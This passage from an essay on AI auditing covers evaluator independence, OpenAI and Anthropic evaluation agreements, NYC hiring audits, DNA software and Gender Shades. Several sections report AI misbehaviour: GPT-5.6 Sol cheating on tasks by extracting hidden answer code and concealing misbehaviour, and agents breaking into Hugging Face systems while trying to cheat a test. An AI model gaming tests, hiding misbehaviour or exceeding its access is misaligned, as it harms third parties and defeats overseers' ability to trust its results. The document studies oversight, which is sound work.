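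Nobody has built this system, and Leonelli acknowledges that nobody knows how to turn a language model's output into a sound measure of evidential strength, or how to match everyday language reliably to the conditions in the diagram. For example, a person who writes that she "helps out" at her brother's shop may or may not be employed. If the model misreads her statement, the network can make valid inferences from a false premise. The language model that writes the final letter could also misdescribe the result, so the applicant would need to see the network's own record. And if the experts draw the diagram wrongly, every record will be wrong despite looking orderly. Leonelli warns that people may trust such records more than a language model's bare answer because the records are so well structured.

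The bank can choose a readable model instead of a language model because its applicants enter their income and debt on a form. It can put those numbers straight into a scoring table and publish the table, which avoids the risk of a language model misreading them. Leonelli argues that organisations in many fields no longer have this choice, and that may be true of an office that has to make sense of thousands of letters. The benefits office would have to use an opaque model to read its letters even if every later step were clear, so it would still need someone to compare what the model extracted with the letters.

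## The independence of AI auditors

The benefits office could compare the letters with its model's readings itself, but it would be checking its own work. The best argument for a separate layer is that whoever builds transparency into a model also decides what it shows. Guide Labs, for example, supplied the concept names that readers of Steerling-8B see. A bank that chooses among equally accurate rule lists needn't mention the ones it rejected. An outside examiner can ask about them and tell the public if the bank's account is wrong.

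Banking has a precedent for this. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise American banks, advised banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find faults and have enough influence to get them fixed. The guidance said that the people validating a model should generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in the verdict, but they could still work for the bank. The precedent supports separating examiners from a model's builders, but not the stronger requirement of separating them from the company that profits from it. A validator employed by the bank may well catch a coding error, which the bank would want to know about, but is less likely to tell the public about a 20-point approval gap.

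OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also argues for outside assessors, as a protection against "self-confirmation". Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to do harm, and invited outsiders to criticise its method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One recommendation concerned a set of questions about laboratory procedures, an earlier version of which had overestimated what models could do. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The outsiders improved the work, but OpenAI decided which of their recommendations to accept.

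### Five kinds of dependence

An auditor's independence depends on who pays her, who selects the people doing the work, who sets the scope of the audit and her level of access, who controls publication, and what other business she has with the company. She may be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

An unpaid auditor can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR accepts no money for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free computing and access to models. METR has disclosed that these benefits, and its work with unreleased models, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Even so, an assessor who hopes for another contract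 has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Companies normally choose which organizations evaluate them, and sometimes which individuals do the work. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams it admitted in November 2026. This may be sensible, since those people will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

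The faults an auditor can find depend on the audit's scope and the auditor's access, including time with the model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and, NPR reported, got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, independent evaluations often need at least 20.

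A company can also affect a test by watching it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators without adequate privacy can't be fully trusted to produce independent results. A company that sees an evaluator's questions could, for example, train its next model to answer them well. In October 2026, AI companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should watch outside teams work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

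Evaluators need less cooperation from a company that has published its model. METR lists 15 reports on particular models, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. A bank that publishes its scoring table also lets anyone examine it, including people it would never hire as auditors.

A company that controls what its auditor publishes can cancel out the auditor's independence in every other respect. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define its confidential information to include anything an assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model, and they require the assessor to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. If the bank used the same terms, an auditor who found a 20-point gap in an unreleased model would need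 the bank's permission to tell anyone.

The table applies these questions to four arrangements from 2026. It has no column for selection because in all four the company decided whom to admit.

| | Payment | Scope and access | Publication | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | None, but free access and computing | The model with and without safeguards, its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report | METR wants access to future models |
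| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack (summer) | None to METR | Six days on site | OpenAI redacted non-public information and gave feedback on the draft | Both want companies to invite outsiders after future incidents |
| Accenture at Anthropic (September) | Anthropic pays | Access like an employee's, with details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | A joint business group |
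| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November) | OpenAI's stated policy is to offer payment | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims and models | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence | Earlier joint research |

### What METR could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it also calls the evaluation "an excellent step forward".

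The same report shows why evaluators need control over their methods. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these figures robust and was free to say so. A company that chose the scoring rule could have quoted the low figure to a regulator and the high one to customers.

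Companies give evaluators advice on methods. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models' abilities through Codex, its coding tool. This probably makes the tests stricter, because a poor setup can make a dangerous model look weak. Evaluators can also try other setups, so the advice seems harmless as long as they are free to ignore it when they have a good reason.

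METR's conclusions about Sol's behaviour were more limited. METR knew that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI had told it about internal incidents. It found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed them. But if a later model showed fewer such incidents, METR couldn't tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether the model behaved better or had learned to avoid detection. It would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

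### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate.

Reuters reports that the team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. This is good evidence for the value of outsiders who can come back and ask for more. If the investigators had accepted what they received at first, they would have based their report on incomplete records, perhaps without knowing how much was missing.

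The investigators also had far more material than three people could read. They reported that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, as Mother Jones recounts. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details, was wrong or sounded too confident. An auditor's independence does not solve this problem. Delegating to AI could even reduce that independence, because an auditor who uses the examined company's own models to read the evidence relies on that company for part of her judgement.

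METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stand by their findings and say the process removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about deterring invitations.

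The investigation was still useful despite these concessions, because it revealed the scale of the attack to the public. Outside evaluators can also refuse to give an opinion. *Scheming research*, a list of evaluations by the safety organisation Apollo Research, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Refusal stops a company from presenting a rushed test as an endorsement, but the public still doesn't learn whether the model is safe.

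### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic promised access similar to an employee's, more than most earlier evaluators had. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). NPR says that this other partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict of interest.

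The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, is an obvious warning. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Nobody has shown that Accenture would do the same, but readers of a favourable report would have no way to tell whether the business relationship had affected it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

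On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how such arrangements should work, with more than 100 signatories. It says that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company. It does not forbid the company to pay the evaluator, but says the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture's arrangement appears to break the rule on other business but not the one on payment. The letter also calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, a time limit on redactions, and the right to go directly to the company's board.

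Many of the people who signed the letter run evaluation organisations, which would gain work if companies followed it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that these organisations are closely tied to the industry through their donors and staff. For example, Page Hedley, who heads the forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

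He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the evaluator is testing its model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Ties like these don't prove that any evaluation was biased. The field is so new that many people able to examine a leading model will have worked at an AI company or alongside one. Excluding them all might leave independent auditors who can't find much. The gap over job offers looks easier to close, since a standard could require evaluators to disclose offers and wait before accepting one.

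### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak were lead authors on the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.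 He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual" in a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, the company refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It denies that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

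OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have privacy reasons for not giving details. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The open letter asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators. An employee who isn't sure what she may say will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what she left out.

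### OpenAI's November agreements

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the four would receive some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

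Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo will examine training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and ask whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo's earlier *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

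OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

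This last right is valuable because readers can discount a finding if they know what the evaluator couldn't see, but it is a poor substitute for the information itself. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, but no document records it. If OpenAI declines to confirm her story, the public may learn only that something is missing.

The other three agreements differ considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms at length:

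- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz says it has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
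- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like consulting than an audit, because its main purpose isn't to hold OpenAI accountable. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if the refusal is to Goodfire's credit, an auditor has a conflict of interest when the company it audits might one day buy it, and few audit rules address this.

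Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

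The companies' position on publication was still changing that autumn. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Since no law fixed these terms, either company could change them for the next evaluator.

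### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

Some people would rather have governments license the evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who would let a bank cite any legitimate reason for a refusal, proposed such a system in 2023 with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, has proposed a similar one. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises the basic idea:

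1. The government sets safety standards that specify outcomes, such as an acceptable level of harm, and leaves the methods open.
2. It licenses private organisations to verify that AI developers meet them.
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return receives partial protection from certain lawsuits.
4. A verifier that fails to ensure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

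The main attraction is that elected governments would decide how much risk to accept, while specialists decided how to measure it. Specialists could update a test much faster than legislatures could amend a law, and competition might reward those who found better tests. Freedman argues that the arrangement would "insulate the facts" from political choices. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes a related case for a bill called the FRONTIER Act, arguing that a market for independent verification would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, so that expertise in AI safety would no longer be mostly within the companies that build the models.

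Scholl objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans into securities and asked an agency to rate them. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The government had certified the agencies too, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating would come years later.

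Scholl adds that customers might not demand strict verifiers. A building's buyer wants it to meet the fire code because she could lose it in a fire. But a business that buys an AI system may prefer the version with fewer restrictions, because other people would suffer much of the harm if it failed. The loan applicant is one of those people. She doesn't choose the bank's model or its verifier, and neither supplier loses her as a customer if the certificate is wrong.

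Hadfield and Clark's version partly addresses this problem, because their private regulators could impose penalties themselves. Scholl says that verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power, so their only serious sanction would be to give up a paying client. But penalties wouldn't entirely solve the problem if a developer could then move to a more lenient regulator. The government would have to watch for that, which would require some of the technical expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

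Another answer is to assign verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That is true if every verifier gets an equal share of the work, but the government could give more work to the more accurate ones. It could measure accuracy with auditing games, in which verifiers examine some models with planted flaws and some sound ones. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate, and a careless one would lose work within months. However, skill at finding planted flaws might not carry over to natural ones.

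The comparison with rating agencies is also imperfect, because AI audits can be harder or easier to check than credit ratings. An agency could read every loan file in a bundle and later count how many borrowers defaulted. But nobody can list everything a language model might do, and a rare catastrophe would provide few cases for judging a verifier's record. For a credit model, however, a second auditor could recalculate the approval gap from the same decisions and expose a false certificate in a day.

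### Paying auditors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a shared fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at spending levels at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

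The best evidence for this kind of reform comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool, and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

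The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much. Auditors of credit models could use repeat measurements quite easily, because a second auditor can run the same applications. This would be harder with a language model, because two honest teams may ask different questions and find different faults.

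Voluntary contributions are a weakness in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, because a company that disliked an assessor's report could threaten to stop paying, and the whole fund might suffer. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, which would give the companies early influence. A compulsory levy on the companies would be safer. Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, though they acknowledge that AI risks may be too large and widespread for insurers to price easily.

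One historical model for independent AI auditing comes from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Boiler owners had good reason to want strict inspections, since an explosion would destroy their own property. AI companies have a similar reason to want inspections for some faults, such as a model that attacks their own systems. A bank has much less to gain from an inspector who finds that its model has been refusing good borrowers from one group.

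Philanthropy is the main alternative today, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a whole profession. Bak-Coleman objects that donors may also have stakes in the industry. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the direct payment, but Anthropic would still choose the nonprofits. Government institutes such as the UK's don't depend on companies for their budgets, but without a legal right of access they still need the companies' permission.

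A common fund would face the same limit. It could choose Apollo's staff and pay their salaries, but Apollo would still need OpenAI's permission to interview an engineer or publish a transcript.

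## What happens after an audit

Consequences are the last part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Suppose the bank's auditor has full access, is independent and publishes the 20-point gap. The gap will remain until a regulator, a court, a customer or the bank's own board acts on her report.

A bank may benefit from commissioning an audit even if nobody acts on the findings. Audit washing means using an audit to gain credibility that its scope or findings don't support. The bank would be doing this if it advertised its model as "independently audited for fairness" when the report had recorded a gap between groups or never measured one, even though the advertisement could be literally true.

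### Audits as ritual

Sociologists described empty auditing long before anyone audited AI. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A school employs certified teachers and has an official curriculum, but the head may rarely check what happens in each classroom. Meyer and Rowan called this separation between formal structure and practice "decoupling". It lets the school stay respectable and the teachers work without interference, as long as nobody inspects too closely.

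In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals and universities despite little evidence that they worked. Auditors often examined an organisation's systems for checking its work instead of the work itself. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people tended to demand more auditing. Power also described the opposite danger, colonisation, in which people change their work to pursue whatever the auditor measures.

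Applied to AI, Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that companies will commission audits when customers or regulators expect them, and that they will change a model no more after a bad result than after a good one. It would count against the theory if audited companies fixed the faults auditors found while comparable unaudited companies left theirs unfixed. Power's account predicts that auditors will mostly check documents and procedures, and that only the figures they measure will improve. It would count against this account if auditors routinely tested the model in use and the improvements also appeared on tests the company hadn't expected.

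Public registers of the algorithms governments use are a related case with a mixed record. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on them. Some critics call the registers "ethics theater", and one study found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. But the same study found that filling in the entries made officials consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was, so the registers were not completely decoupled from practice.

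### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly hiring audits mentioned earlier, is a good test because it has produced a public record since July 2023. Employers must also post a summary of each audit's results and tell applicants that an automated tool is being used. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. Its main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the bank's model were a hiring tool, group B's ratio would be 40/60, or 0.67.

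American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such minimum. City guidance says employers needn't act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, so an employer could post the 0.67 and keep using the tool. Yet *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes early news reports that the law would make companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

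*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students spent up to half an hour per employer looking for the required documents in autumn 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it isn't representative of the city.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer might therefore need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check. The study's term for this situation is "null compliance". The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to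 them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the study were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though nobody outside the company knows why.

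Missing data can also make a tool's ratio look better. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, and they calculated that many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule if applicants of unknown sex or race were counted. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 176 of the women. The ratio is 44% divided by 50%, or 0.88. Another 100 men and 100 women leave the question blank, and the tool advances 60 of these men and 20 of these women. With everyone included, the ratio would be 39.2% divided by 52%, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

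The prescribed measure can miss a problem even when the data are complete. For tools that score candidates, the audit reports how many in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% might interview almost no women, even if half the women scored above the median.

### Who enforced it

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to meet these duties. In a December 2025 review, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, judged the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They called the city's complaints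 line posing as members of the public, and 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Sources disagree even about why the department failed to look for violations. *Null Compliance* says that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report the Comptroller's finding that the department had this power but rarely used it. The Comptroller's view seems more plausible, since the department had reviewed those 32 companies on its own initiative.

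The Comptroller's report was itself an audit, and the department decided how to respond. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. In August 2026, the Comptroller reported that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations from his earlier audit, in 2023, of its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

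Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). In September 2026, it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The case did not involve hiring software, but it shows that the department can secure a large payment when it pursues a company.

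Local Law 144's record fits the theory of ritual auditing only partly. Under decoupling, we would expect many companies to display audits that changed nothing, but few displayed an audit at all. If employers withheld bad results, they presumably expected someone to use those results against them. *Null Compliance* suggests that a company might prefer paying the city's fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers also stopped using the tools because of the law, even without enforcement. This changed how they hire, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tools treat applicants more equally.

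### A standard that is easy to meet

In American criminal courts, an audit can have serious consequences. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the result if an unknown person contributed instead

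Before using such software in casework, a laboratory must test it in a study that amounts to an audit. A judge may then rely on that study when deciding whether a jury should hear the software's result.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these audits with ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020. The standard is meant to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that laboratories don't use it on others. The paper concludes that all five audits could pass as compliant, but that none used observed failures to set such limits.

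An analyst has to estimate one important input, the number of people whose DNA is in the sample. Two of the laboratories tested the software with the true number. In an audit by New York City's medical examiner, analysts made the estimate themselves and guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused some of the software's errors. According to the audit report, a trained analyst would notice certain faulty results and rerun the software, but the medical examiner didn't test whether analysts do. In some cases, the software's developer seems to have carried out part or all of the audit.

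The standard permits this because many of its requirements are vague. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" a matter without specifying what test would be enough. Samples must represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the laboratory doesn't have to state what that casework is, so no reader can show that the samples were the wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues read each requirement as leniently as possible, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. Only one of the five audits is presented as following ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. The study therefore shows what the standard allows, not that laboratories exploited it. All five audits concern the same program, STRmix, and many laboratories that use it haven't published their audits.

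Audits do have consequences here, but courts can base them on the wrong thing. One federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. Two others excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. A judge can enforce a limit that an audit states. But an audit that only calls the software fit for its purpose can make weak evidence look strong, which would be audit washing even if everyone in the laboratory believed the report.

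### Facial analysis after a public audit

*Gender Shades*, the best-known successful AI audit, had no legal force. Published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, it tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

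Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
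| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit and tested their own programs, but their error rates were still close to those the named companies had started with. Meyer and Rowan's theory doesn't predict this pattern.

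The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The first round didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved, after starting out even worse. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the companies at random. And because the follow-up used the same photographs, the named companies might have improved mainly on faces like those, as Power's idea of colonisation would suggest. Testing on new faces would have been a better check.

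The audit's circumstances probably contributed a lot to its success. Anyone could buy access to the programs, so the auditors needed no permission to test them or to publish. The result was a single embarrassing number that customers could compare between rivals. The companies also wanted accurate programs, and could fix the fault without giving up anything they valued. A bank whose model has a 20-point gap may have to accept lower profits to narrow it, and its applicants can't test the model themselves. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that audits can also work on a company that would rather not change, but its auditors reported to a regulator with power over the factories.

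### When a company gains by fixing the fault

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a mathematical model of why companies produce safety documents and still leave harms in place. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a bank that rents its credit model. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The vendor decides how easy to make the system to audit, and how much to spend on reducing harm.
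2. The bank adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, and decides how closely to monitor it.
3. If the system causes harm and evidence of this reaches a regulator, the vendor pays a penalty.

The vendor does only what the minimum standard requires, because any further openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. The bank monitors less if switching vendors is expensive, because evidence of harm is of little use to a customer that can't leave. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning the vendor meets the visible standard but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

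The vendor's effort to reduce harm, e, is

e = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (H + Δ)

Here H is the vendor's exposure to enforcement from ordinary evidence, including evidence from the bank's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure that an independent audit creates. Effort stops rising once it has eliminated the harm.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. With high switching costs and no independent audit, it is 37%. Making switching easier lowers the chance to 27%. An independent audit eliminates the harm, however hard switching is, if Δ is at or above the model's threshold of about 0.42.

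The threshold is the point at which the vendor does as much as society would want, but weaker audits can also reduce the chance of harm. With high switching costs and Δ at 0.2, the same equations put that chance at about 19%, roughly half of what it was without an audit. A purely ceremonial audit changes nothing in this model because its Δ is zero.

Burnat and Davidson say that independence, access, publication rights and enforcement determine whether a real audit reaches the threshold. That is a reasonable interpretation, but only enforcement appears in the equations. The model does not show how much access an auditor needs, or how far a company's right to redact the auditor's report would reduce Δ.

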